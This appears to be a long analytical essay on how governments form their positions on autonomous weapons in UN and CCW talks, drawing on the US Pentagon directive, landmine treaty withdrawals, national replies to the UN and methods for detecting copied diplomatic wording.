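If governments mostly borrow their answers, many should vote, endorse bloc statements and sign joint declarations, which take little work, while far fewer send their own replies or propose wording during the drafting. The same phrases should recur across the members of a bloc and from year to year in their speeches. Shared wording alone would not settle the matter, since governments can reach the same conclusion separately or adopt a text after studying it. The timing of changes may be better evidence, because a borrowed position should stay the same even if the technology changes, and shift when the bloc's text changes, a patron asks or a new diplomat arrives.

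Delegates with borrowed positions should also struggle when someone asks them to explain a phrase or choose between two versions of it. Their capitals should have no official responsible for the subject and no record of an argument between ministries, and the statement should have no effect on what the armed forces buy or how they train. If the item dropped off the agenda for a year, nobody in the ministry would have reason to keep working on it.

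## The view that interests are settled at home and forums only display them

In the third view, forums have little influence on what a government wants if it already has a policy when the UN's letter arrives. The learning and borrowing views both start with a government that has none. Some governments, though, already know what their allies expect, and their armed forces have decided what to build. Their diplomats' job in Geneva is to defend the resulting policy.

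The view can also account for countries with no weapons programme. A state that will never build autonomous weapons gives up nothing by supporting a ban, and it may be safer under one. If it relies on a large power for protection, it has good reason to learn that power's position before stating its own. Its diplomats can work this out without knowing anything about sensors or software. They may still copy their statement, but from governments whose interests they already share. That would explain which texts governments borrow, a question that Meyer and colleagues' theory leaves open.

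### A policy a year older than the talks

The United States is the clearest example. On 21 November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced. The CCW's parties did not agree to discuss the subject until a year later. Others had already raised the issue. A UN human rights expert warned about lethal robots in 2010, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban two days before the directive came out, but two days is too short to draft and clear 15 pages of weapons policy.

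The directive required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers had to test each weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. A weapon had to finish its attack within the time its operator intended. If it could not, it had to stop or ask for further input. Trained operators had to be able to understand the weapon's controls and switch its functions on and off.

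For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials had to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Lawyers had to review it at both stages. The Pentagon exempted semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It also exempted supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets, and some non-lethal weapons, such as those that jam equipment. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary of defense could waive the senior officials' review but not the legal one.

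US policy still does not prohibit these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). American officials have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons and situations. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review (Human Rights Watch 2023), so the approval procedure had gone unused for its first six years.

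The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, almost nine years after experts first met in Geneva. If the talks had changed American thinking, the revision would probably have shown it. A defence official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The new version ran to 24 pages, by Breaking Defense's count. It included a flowchart to help officials decide which weapons needed senior review, and provided for a working group to advise on them.

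The U.S. Department of Defense's new directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), required weapons to stay within an intended area as well as an intended time. It also required fresh approval for substantially modified weapons and incorporated five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. Other changes loosened the rules. Supervised systems could now defend uncrewed vehicles without senior review, and testing no longer had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as intended, only provide "sufficient confidence" that it would. Most of these changes seem to come from new technology and the Pentagon's own AI policies.

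The Geneva talks may have prompted one edit. The 2012 text had warned against "loss of control" of a weapon to unauthorised parties, meaning that somebody might hijack it. The 2023 text dropped "control" from that passage because, an official explained, the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. Human Rights Watch points out that American diplomats had repeatedly objected to the same word in the talks, where many other governments want rules requiring "meaningful human control". If the talks did prompt the edit, the Pentagon learned from them to word its existing policy more carefully, but they did not change the policy.

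The next revision began in Washington too. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year to keep pace with AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had clashed earlier that year with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

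The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. A memo of 30 November 2026 set October 2027 as the target for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In the same month, the United States and Russia resisted binding rules at the CCW's review conference. An analyst who knew only about the planned command could have predicted the American position fairly well.

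### Choosing a forum where one state can block

A government that has made up its mind may still care a great deal about where others discuss the subject. On 1 November 2023, Russia's representative explained to the First Committee why his country would vote against the draft resolution on autonomous weapons. He called the CCW's expert group the "only and best forum" for the subject and accused the draft's sponsors of trying to undermine it (United Nations, 2023). He argued that the states doing research and practical work on these weapons all took part in the group, and that it struck a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and countries' "legitimate defence interests". Russia wanted the work to continue there, by consensus.

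He also objected that the draft dwelt on the risks and ignored evidence, presented to the expert group, that such weapons help with defence, counter-terrorism and mines. Russia argued that they could make fewer errors than human operators, and that existing international law already applied to them in full and did not need adapting. It therefore opposed both a binding treaty and a moratorium.

This position is coherent, and other delegations could dispute its claims about law and technology. Participation is no reason to prefer the CCW, though, because every state that takes part in it also has a seat in the First Committee. The CCW differs in that it has specialists and requires consensus. The consensus rule probably matters more to a government that opposes any treaty. In the First Committee, Russia could only vote against the draft, which passed anyway.

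The United States voted yes but wanted the talks to stay in the CCW. Its representative called the convention "uniquely appropriate" because it brings together diplomatic, military, legal and technical experts. She opposed any parallel process. She also said that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument and that governments should first clarify how existing law applies, using draft articles that the United States had submitted with six allies. Such a request for more groundwork can be reasonable, but it can also postpone a treaty indefinitely. The United States and Russia therefore agreed on a good deal despite voting differently.

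Iran abstained, partly on procedural grounds. It complained that the draft did not define the weapons, brought human rights into the wrong committee, and referred to a meeting that had excluded some states. Only the first complaint has much to do with autonomous weapons.

These arguments may be sincere. Some of the officials who spoke to Blanchard and Goussac valued the CCW's specialists, and many wanted the main military powers involved because rules that those powers ignored would restrain very little. Blanchard and Goussac also found that governments weigh many considerations at home, including timing and their adversaries' plans, but rarely mention them in the talks, so the debate can look like a simple choice for or against a treaty. If they are right, forums don't display governments' interests very well.

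### Landmines and a changed threat

At the same meeting, the First Committee voted on its yearly resolution supporting the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. India abstained, citing its long borders, although it regularly attends the treaty's meetings as an observer. Cuba said it could not give up mines while American hostility continued. Both governments had had 26 years to hear the arguments for a ban. Although India would not accept a ban, it had accepted limits under a CCW protocol on mines, which it said took account of states' "legitimate defence requirements". It reported that it had stopped making undetectable mines, as the protocol required.

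Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine all voted for the resolution that day. They had joined the treaty between 2003 and 2012 (Delval and Rogers, 2026). In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving it (Defence24, *Poland and the Baltic States to Resume Use of Anti-Personnel Mines*, 2025), which fits their ministries' usual concern with military usefulness. Latvia stated in its formal notice that it "has reconsidered its position" (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025). In its own notice, Poland blamed the aggressive behaviour of Russia and Belarus (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025).

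The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow early in 2026. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. Ukraine also announced that it would leave. But withdrawal takes six months, and if a country is at war when it gives notice, the withdrawal cannot take effect until the fighting ends, as a Ukrainian lawmaker explained in Media Center Ukraine's *Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention involves key procedural hurdles for Ukraine* (2025). In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead.

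These governments had held their positions for more than a decade and abandoned them because of a war, not because of anything said in a forum, which strongly supports the view that interests decide. But they still voted for the resolution in November 2023, 20 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. They were not voting yes to everything. At the same meeting, five of the six abstained on a resolution supporting the treaty against cluster munitions, which those five had never joined. Lithuania, then a member, voted in favour.

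Their votes therefore matched their treaty memberships better than the threat they faced. Perhaps their armed forces needed time to study how mines were working in Ukraine, or none of them wanted to be the first to leave. Their diplomats may also have been repeating the previous year's vote. Someone relying on the voting record would have had no warning of the withdrawals.

### Statements that trap their speakers

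The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig gives a reason to doubt that forums only display interests. In *The Community Trap* (2001), he asked why the European Union agreed to admit the former communist states of Central and Eastern Europe when several members expected to lose money or influence. The members had declared for decades that their community was open to all European democracies, and supporters of enlargement quoted those declarations back at them. The reluctant governments could not object openly without looking as if they had never meant what they said, so they went along, although Schimmelfennig does not think anybody persuaded them.

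Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. It works on any government that cares about its credibility, whether or not the government believed what it said. Even a statement that an official copied in an afternoon could later limit what the government can do.

Russia used the same technique in 2023, using the other parties' earlier agreement against them. To argue that the discussion belonged in the CCW, its representative cited principles on autonomous weapons and the final document of the convention's 2021 review conference, both of which those parties had accepted by consensus.

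Entrapment can also happen at home. In 2019 the Dutch parliament adopted a resolution calling for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Goussac cite this resolution, Germany's 2021 coalition agreement and the Norwegian government's platform of the same year as cases where people at home directly affect the position a government can take abroad. A Dutch minister who opposed binding rules in Geneva would have had to explain this to parliament. The Netherlands still worked on voluntary measures as well. It started a series of summits on military AI with South Korea, and the document from the 2024 summit committed its supporters to little more than further discussion.

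The Dutch position did come from home, as the interests view holds. But that does not explain why the parliament took up the subject when it did, more than five years after the CCW did. The talks may have brought the subject to members' attention, though the resolution alone cannot show this.

Critics can also quote the Pentagon's directive. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report waivers and, within 30 days, any change to the directive. After the president ordered the 2026 rewrite, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary listing the safeguards in the existing text. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The letter cannot stop the rewrite, but it would have been harder to write if the Pentagon had never published its standards.

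Treaties should restrict governments more than statements do. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other members of the landmine treaty rejected Ukraine's suspension because the treaty does not allow one. Suspending its old commitment therefore hurt Ukraine diplomatically, but the country was under attack and announced the suspension anyway. Entrapment probably depends on what a government would lose by staying consistent. The reluctant EU members risked money and influence, while Ukraine and its neighbours feared for their territory.

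### The danger of asking too early

If public positions are hard to abandon, it may be a mistake to ask for them before governments understand the technology. Some of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees worried that a treaty written before anyone had seen autonomous weapons do serious harm would address the wrong dangers. It might focus on machines that hunt people, for example, when the most common ones turn out to be defences against incoming fire. Some also thought only a shocking incident would produce rules. They pointed to the treaty on cluster munitions, which governments adopted two years after Israel used those weapons in Lebanon.

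The landmine withdrawals are only a partial warning about this, because armies understood mines well in 1997. If the departing governments misjudged anything when they joined, it was Russia. But their experience shows that a treaty is harder to revise than a national policy. The Pentagon gave its 2012 directive an expiry date, and a president can order a new version in 90 days.

A reply to a UN letter has no legal force, so a government can change it at any time. But officials tend to reuse what their country has said before, so a hurried first paragraph may be repeated for years. A government that does not yet know its interests may therefore be wise to answer vaguely.

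Waiting is also risky. In 2013 the UN expert Christof Heyns warned that if governments left the issue too long, "the matter will, quite literally, be taken out of human hands". A government also has more to lose by restricting a weapon once officers and companies depend on it. The November 2026 memo, for example, called for guidance on military career fields in robotics as well as a new headquarters. Questions raised early reach at least some governments before that dependence develops.

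### Military stakes and allies as predictors

An analyst who accepted this view would study speeches less and defence budgets, threats and alliances more. The view implies that governments building or buying autonomous weapons will resist binding rules however many sessions they attend, while governments with nothing to give up will support them from the start. It also implies that allies will move together. Britain's decision to back the cluster munitions treaty, for instance, helped to bring in other countries with stockpiles, according to Blanchard and Goussac. Finally, it implies that positions will change after an invasion, an election, a large weapons purchase or a shift in an ally's policy, but hardly ever after a working group's report.

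Testing this view requires identifying each government's interests in advance. Otherwise it can explain any position, because an analyst can always explain support for a ban as an interest in reputation and opposition as an interest in security. The strongest evidence against the view would be a government with a large military stake that accepted limits after years of talks, even though neither its enemies nor its allies had changed. China's signing of the nuclear test ban comes close, but American and Japanese pressure makes even that case hard to interpret.

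## How to tell an informed position from boilerplate, and what caused it

All three views predict what governments will say after a forum has asked them, so comparing the views requires a way to tell from outside whether a government has done its own analysis. Votes are a poor guide. *Disunited Nations?* (2018) compares governments' votes in the General Assembly with their speeches at its General Debate. In 1974 the Greek and Turkish speeches showed an open quarrel, yet the two countries' votes that year were more alike than those of any other two NATO members. Written replies give an outsider more to judge, although Blanchard and Goussac found that officials leave many of their real considerations out of them.

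### Five signs of an informed position

A government that has studied autonomous weapons should be able to define them, because the definition determines what a rule would cover. The UN Secretary-General reported in 2024 that several governments had suggested excluding some air and missile defences, partly because their software follows fixed rules instead of estimating probabilities. A government that owns such defences and calls for a ban without a definition cannot know whether the ban would cover its own equipment. The Dutch definition includes weapons that need only "merely nominal" human input after activation, which would presumably cover a weapon whose operator approves every target without looking. A reasoned refusal to settle on a definition should also count as a sign of an informed position. Mexico argued that governments could start regulating without one, and warned that a narrow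 definition would miss future systems while a vague one would create grey areas.

An informed government should also take a side on something other governments dispute. Saying that international law applies to these weapons does not meet this test, since Russia and Austria both say so. Supporting some form of prohibition or regulation is also safe, because 47 of the 58 submissions from states and organisations did so, by Automated Decision Research's count. Only 12 referred to a need to ban weapons that target people, which makes that a riskier position. South Korea took a risk in the other direction by arguing that human involvement is not always necessary for a weapon to comply with the laws of war. A government can copy a controversial position as easily as a safe one, but it is more likely to have to defend the controversial one afterwards.

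Reasons specific to a country are harder to copy. A simple check is to replace the country's name with another and see whether anything in the reply becomes false. Kiribati told the UN that it had experienced 33 nuclear tests on two of its islands between 1957 and 1962, and that it was therefore alarmed by the idea of autonomous systems in nuclear decisions. Few other governments could truthfully say the same. Specific reasons can still be inaccurate. Serbia described itself as the victim, in 1999, of "similar autonomous weapons systems of only a slightly older generation". The comparison is loose, because NATO bombed Serbia that year with missiles and bombs aimed at targets that people had chosen.

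The reply should also name who is responsible for the subject at home. Spain, for instance, cited an AI strategy that its defence ministry had approved in July 2023. Such a claim is easier to test than a statement of principle, because an outsider can look up a strategy or ask whether a committee has met. Governments sometimes have good reasons to keep these details private, and a small ministry may have only one person to name. Outsiders can also check replies from parties to the CCW against a list of national contacts, which the convention's secretariat draws from the parties' annual reports, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

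Finally, an informed position should change when the facts change, which can only be judged by comparing texts over time. The events of November 2026 provide a test. Several governments had endorsed the Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026, but the CCW's parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold reported. Those governments now have to decide whether to wait, move the talks elsewhere or accept something weaker. If a government's speech next year still calls for a treaty by 2026, it is probably reusing old text without reviewing it. But borrowed positions also change when the bloc's text does, so it matters whether a government gives a reason for the change and whether it moved before or after its bloc.

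Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. A desk officer can copy a definition or an opinion from someone else's paper in minutes, but would have to invent a national committee or a reason rooted in the country's own history. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence, because a government may have done the analysis and sent only a summary.

### Counting copied words

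Looking for these signs takes judgement, so it helps to count copied wording as well. In *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal looked for shared wording in the labour and environmental clauses of 348 trade agreements. They distinguish boilerplate, where the wording is nearly identical, from a template, which only tells drafters what to cover. They detect boilerplate by comparing sequences of five consecutive words. An analyst can use the same method to calculate what share of the five-word sequences in a government's reply also appears in an earlier statement by its bloc.

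In an invented example, a government sends a 404-word reply. The reply contains 400 five-word sequences, since one begins at every word except the last four. If 260 of them also appear in a declaration that the government's regional group issued the year before, the copied share is 260 ÷ 400, or 65 percent.

Peacock and colleagues use a different measure, cosine similarity, which also depends on the length of the other text. If the declaration contains 1,600 sequences, and none occurs twice in either text, the cosine is 260 ÷ √(400 × 1,600), or about 0.33. Cosine similarity is good for measuring how alike two treaties are. The simple share is better for a government's reply because it measures how much of the reply came from elsewhere, regardless of how much of the declaration the government used.

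Matching sequences of five words is a compromise. Any two texts on autonomous weapons will share many single words and pairs by chance, while much longer sequences would miss copying that someone had lightly edited. Even with five, changing one word in the middle of a passage breaks five sequences, so an officer who copied a text and replaced every fifth word with a synonym would score zero for overlap without adding any new ideas.

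The analyst also has to remove words that everybody uses. The CCW's full title is 25 words long and contains 21 five-word sequences, so a government that spells it out once in a 404-word reply would count as having copied 5 percent of its text. Many governments also repeat the wording of the question. Peacock and colleagues kept to agreements in English because reuse is hard to detect across languages, but the UN also received replies in Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Two governments may have sent the same Spanish sentence and had it translated differently.

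A score also means little unless we know how much copying is normal. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared several hundred trade agreements and found that most copy the great majority of their content word for word from existing ones. At least one hundred copy 80 percent or more, according to the abstract of a later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019). These agreements have legal force, and governments often negotiate them for three years or longer. By that standard, a score of 65 percent for a letter to the UN would not be unusual.

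### Informed copying and uninformed originality

A high score often has a cause other than ignorance. Peacock and colleagues found that states reuse clauses mainly because it saves effort, and found no systematic evidence that powerful states impose their wording on weaker ones. Familiar wording is easier to negotiate, and lawyers already know how others have interpreted it. Allee and Elsig suggest that copying may be an efficient strategy for states with little negotiating capacity. A government may also study a text, agree with all of it and see no point in paraphrasing.

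Reused text is easier to interpret if we know whose words a government has reused and whether it acknowledged the source. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) sorts text overlaps between scientific articles by whether the two articles share an author, one cites the other, or neither. Overlaps with a shared author were about ten times as frequent as those with a citation and about a hundred times as frequent as those with neither. So most of what looked like widespread copying was scientists reusing their own work.

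The replies on autonomous weapons include similar cases. Sierra Leone filled much of its submission with a communiqué from a West African conference. The submission would score very high for copying, but Sierra Leone had hosted the conference a month earlier, and its president had taken part. Kiribati quoted long passages on definitions and prohibitions from the International Committee of the Red Cross. It named the source each time and seems to have chosen the passages deliberately. It was less careful when it said that it based its call for a treaty on the views of "regional States", because the declarations it listed came from West Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Kiribati is in the Pacific.

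A mistake carried over from another text can be better evidence of careless copying than a high similarity score. Allee and Elsig give the example of a 2008 trade agreement between Canada and Peru. Its annexes on government procurement contain a "Schedule of Colombia", apparently left over from the agreement Canada was negotiating with Colombia at the same time.

A low score can also mislead, because a government can write every word itself and still know very little. Honduras's reply to the UN does not read like anyone else's. In it, Honduras recommended seminars and courses, warned about hackers and observed that the world is constantly changing. Near the end, it wrote that "Honduras has basic autonomous weapons systems", but did not say what they were. If that is literally true, it is one of the most important statements in any of the replies, and Honduras should have explained it. More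 probably, Honduras used the term loosely for drones or automated equipment. A clear definition would have settled the matter, but Honduras did not give one of its own.

### Who answered the UN in 2024

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) counts 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, equal to nearly two fifths of the UN's 193 members. Far fewer countries wrote their own, since only 49 of the submissions came from individual states. The rest came from groups of states, conferences and international organisations. The Secretary-General's report prints 43 of the individual replies, from 42 UN members and the State of Palestine. The other six, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Brazil, Chile, El Salvador, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago, are in Automated Decision Research's overview but not in the printed report.

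The higher figure, 74, includes governments that answered only through a group. It adds 17 that only signed joint replies and 14 EU members covered only by the EU's reply to the 43 that sent their own. Counting every member of the Caribbean and West African blocs, whose declarations the UN also received, would raise the total further. About a quarter of UN members had sent their own text by August 2024, and that share is the better measure of how many governments had worked out what to say.

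All five permanent members of the Security Council replied, but of Africa's 54 UN members, only Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone sent individual replies. A lack of staff or interest does not explain every missing reply. Ukraine and Türkiye make and use armed drones and surely know more about autonomy in weapons than many governments that replied, yet neither sent its own reply. The Secretary-General called the numerous replies evidence of strong interest in the subject. They show that some governments were interested, but they are not evidence either way about the majority that did not reply.

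### A short reply and a detailed one

Malawi's reply is two paragraphs long and came from its mission to the UN. Malawi did not define autonomous weapons, but it called for a binding treaty and a ban on systems that target people. It also said the General Assembly should consider opening negotiations in 2024, alongside talks elsewhere. The choice of forum was a real one, because 27 of the 58 submissions considered the CCW a suitable or preferable forum. But Malawi gave no reason connected with its own borders, armed forces or region, and named nobody at home responsible for the subject, so every sentence would still make sense under another country's name.

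One sentence of Malawi's reply shares wording with the submission that the campaign Stop Killer Robots sent five days earlier. The sentence, which deals with the weapons that a treaty would not ban, begins "all other autonomous weapons systems should be regulated through", proposes limits and duties, and gives their purpose as "meaningful human control over the use of force". Both quoted phrases appear in the campaign's submission, and so do ten of the sentence's 19 five-word sequences (53 percent). This is a very small sample, and both texts may have drawn on an older one. But an analyst who compared Malawi's reply only with African statements would have missed the overlap.

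An official in Malawi's government may have read the campaign's arguments, discussed them with the defence ministry and decided they were right. Nothing in the reply shows that this happened, so we know that Malawi had a clear position but not how much thought went into it.

According to Luxembourg's reply, which is about three pages long, the government set up a working group of several ministries in July 2022 to propose a national position, and domestic rules and controls to apply until there were international ones. After comparing existing definitions, the group settled on one covering weapons "capable of identifying, selecting and deploying force against a target without human intervention". This includes "identifying", the step the chair of the Geneva talks restored to his draft in 2026.

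Luxembourg also took sides and usually explained why. Unlike China, it wanted to drop the word "lethal", because an attack can break the laws of war without killing anyone. It argued that governments should concentrate on the degree of human intervention, which it considered a better basis for a definition than a machine's autonomy. It was also unusually practical about military routine. It said that armed forces should write precise procedures from the moment they consider acquiring such a weapon, that operators should be able to switch it off if it acts against their will, and that somebody should review its legal compliance after deployment.

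Luxembourg's reply is weakest on the country itself, with almost nothing about its own forces, industry or threats. Another European government could have sent most of it. Luxembourg had just submitted a joint paper in Geneva with Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Norway, so some of the reply's wording may match that paper, which Luxembourg helped to write. Even so, the working group and the reasoning behind the definition make it fairly safe to call this an informed position.

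### What would have happened without the request

Luxembourg's working group began 17 months before the General Assembly asked for views, so the UN's letter cannot have caused it. Some of the other serious preparation that governments described also came before the letter. The Dutch foreign minister set out the basis of his country's policy in a letter to parliament in June 2022. Singapore announced principles for military AI in 2021, after several years of consulting engineers, military planners and lawyers. The CCW talks, which began in 2014, may have prompted some of this work, but we cannot tell from the replies alone.

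It is hard to tell whether the talks made governments better informed, because interested governments choose to take part. The UN printed individual replies from 43 governments, 40 of which belong to the CCW. Those 40 are 31 percent of the treaty's 128 parties, going by UNODA's March 2025 list. Of the 67 UN members outside the treaty, only Egypt, Fiji and Kiribati sent individual replies, or about 4 percent. A government that already cares about weapons law, and has the diplomats to follow it, is more likely both to join the treaty and to answer letters about the subject, so the gap doesn't show that membership makes governments engage. It might be almost as large even if governments had learned nothing from the Geneva talks.

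Governments were also subject to other influences at the time of the UN's request. Stop Killer Robots, by its own account a coalition of more than 250 organisations and academic partners, dates from 2012, so governments have heard from campaigners for as long as the CCW has discussed the subject. While officials were drafting their 2024 replies, Austria held a conference in Vienna with participants from 144 countries, and there were reports that Israel was using AI to help choose targets in Gaza. Greece, Ireland, Kiribati and Mexico all mentioned the Vienna conference in their replies. Their officials may have learned more at the two-day conference than from the UN's request, which they had for months.

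There is also no comparison group, because UNODA wrote to every member and observer state on the same day. If UNODA had written to a randomly chosen half of them, researchers could have compared the two halves a few years later. Nobody can observe what a government would have known in 2024 without the letter, so researchers have to rely on weaker comparisons.

The simplest comparison is of the same government before and after the request. Sierra Leone offered to host its regional conference after the Assembly adopted the 2023 resolution, and within four months West African ministers had met and agreed a text. The agenda item probably had some effect here. But Sierra Leone had co-sponsored the resolution and had already worked on a draft treaty text in Geneva, so the resolution explains the date of the conference better than it explains the country's interest. A before-and-after comparison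 also cannot separate the effect of the request from that of a war or a new weapon that appeared in between. One remedy would be to check whether the same ministry became better informed over those years about another new military technology that no forum had asked about.

Comparing CCW parties with other states is more useful if we measure how much each group changed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that parties' statements averaged 1.5 of the five signs in 2014 and 3 in 2024, while non-parties' rose from 1 to 1.5. Parties would have gained 1.5 signs and non-parties 0.5, so the estimated effect of membership would be one sign. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as news from Ukraine. It still assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when one is richer and has more diplomats in Geneva.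 Some non-parties may also have learned from the autonomous weapons talks, which they can attend, and that would make the estimate too low.

A third method is to compare governments that joined the CCW early with those that joined late. If governments learn from the talks, a late joiner's statements should show few signs of an informed position at first and more after several sessions, while those of a similar country that joined years before should already show them. Singapore is a poor test because it joined in March 2024, well after it had written its own principles. A better test would be a government that joined for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons, perhaps to accept the CCW's rules on mines or because its parliament had cleared a backlog of treaties. Even then, the researcher would need dated evidence from inside the ministry, such as when it first assigned an official to the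 subject and what that official was reading when the first draft circulated.

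## Autonomous weapons: what the talks since 2013 did to national positions

The parties to the CCW agreed in late 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years. Most governments had no policy on these weapons when the talks began. If repeatedly being asked for a position makes governments learn about the subject, their positions should have become more specific over these thirteen years.

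### From science fiction to eleven principles

Brazil and France proposed the first meeting, which took place in 2014. The parties asked only for a discussion of "questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that governments felt little urgency and could treat the subject as a problem for the future because the autonomous weapons of the time had caused no public outrage.

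Officials from developing countries often thought autonomous weapons were not their problem. *Norm-making and the Global South* (Bode, 2019) quotes an interviewee who said their governments typically saw a "science fiction issue that does not affect them directly". A second interviewee described doubts that talks would help, since powerful countries would build what they liked anyway. Pakistan was an exception, largely because of drone strikes on its territory. India's early contribution focused on sovereignty and territorial integrity, old themes of the Non-Aligned Movement that a diplomat could apply to almost any weapon. Brazil was more specific, asking in 2014 whether a machine could ever distinguish civilians from combatants.

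Developing countries then became much more active. Bode counted the parties that contributed formally to each year's meetings and found that the number from the Global South doubled between 2014 and 2018. Over the same period, the number of speakers who wanted a ban rose from 5 to 18. By early 2019, 74 parties had contributed at least once, 39 from the Global South and 35 from the Global North.

But the treaty then had 125 parties, 72 of them from the Global South, and 33 of those 72 had made no formal contribution in seven meetings. Some of them may have felt represented by a joint statement from the Non-Aligned Movement or the African Group. In its April 2018 statement, the African Group took a strong position, calling it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" for humans to give up control to machines, but did not say what a person would have to do to remain in control.

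Bode argues that these governments were making international norms, not merely receiving them. They used the CCW as a platform and allied with campaigners, much as Norway and Canada had done on landmines and cluster munitions. She objects to the suggestion that they worked with campaigners because they lacked information of their own. Her evidence consists of public statements, two interviews and her own observation of two sessions. It is good on how often the governments spoke and how forceful they became, but weaker on who developed their ideas. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, introduced the main idea, "meaningful human control", and governments including Costa Rica and Brazil then tried to work out what it should mean in law.

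In 2014, 2015 and 2016 Ecuador condemned leaving decisions to kill to machines as "inacceptable and inadmissible", the kind of repetition that the borrowing view predicts. In 2021 it was one of the ten governments behind a working paper that proposed elements for a set of rules. Other members of the group may have written most of that paper, but after seven years of talks Ecuador had moved from condemning the weapons to supporting particular rules for them.

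At the end of 2016 the parties made the talks more formal by replacing the yearly meetings of experts with the Group of Governmental Experts. The group began with four themes: how to characterise the weapons, what legal and ethical problems they raise, what they mean for armed forces, and how people and machines interact. In 2019 it adopted 11 guiding principles. They affirm that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

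Every government in the group could accept these principles, partly because the group adopted them without prejudice to the main dispute, which was over what should come next. A government could endorse all 11 and still want a treaty, a political declaration or no new document at all. A ministry with no policy could use the principles as a summary of what was safe to say, and an official could write a respectable speech from them without consulting anybody.

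More governments then began to favour a "two-tier" approach, which would ban weapons that could never be lawful and set limits on the rest. This demands more than supporting human control, because a government has to say which weapons belong in which tier. By 2023 the group also had definitions from 36 countries, a little more than a quarter of the treaty's present membership. Most parties had still not defined what they were discussing. The definitions had not all come from one source, though, and Blanchard and Goussac found governments still divided over them in 2025.

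### One phrase under pressure

In 2024 the group began work on a draft that its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called a "rolling text". Delegations read it repeatedly, and he tried to keep the wording that attracted provisional consensus. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that avoided calling the text a draft treaty.

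One disputed phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", looks like a compromise between two older phrases. Many governments wanted "meaningful human control", while American policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American diplomats had objected to the word "control". The new phrase included both nouns and an adjective close to the American one. If the group had stopped there, every government could have kept its position and read the phrase to suit it.

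The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), went on to list measures by which governments should ensure such judgement and control:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- effects that the users can anticipate and control, including through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself, for example through machine learning during an operation, without human intervention;
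- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- operation within a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

Suppose our diplomat's country plans to buy drones that circle for several hours and attack any enemy radar they detect. She can endorse "human control" without consulting anyone. To endorse the second measure, she needs to know how long the drones fly, how large an area they search, and whether the air force would accept a limit on how many radars they may attack without further approval. For the third, she needs to ask the manufacturer whether the software adjusts itself in flight. The last measure has the largest consequences because "military objects", read literally, does not include soldiers, so a government that accepted it would be agreeing that these weapons should not target people. A delegate who understood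 this would either welcome the wording or try to change it.

The same draft tried to settle the argument about the word "lethal", which China wanted to keep and Luxembourg wanted to drop. The word stayed in the weapons' name, but under a new paragraph a weapon could still qualify if its users meant only to damage objects or injure people. Under another paragraph, a weapon would still count as autonomous if an operator described the targets in advance and the weapon then found and attacked them by itself. Writing provisions like these requires knowing what the disagreement is about.

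Governments could still agree to the draft at little risk, because it says that states "should" take the listed measures, and no part of it had consensus until all of it did. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that In den Bosch was struggling to get agreement even on non-binding elements. He also expected governments to miss the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty.

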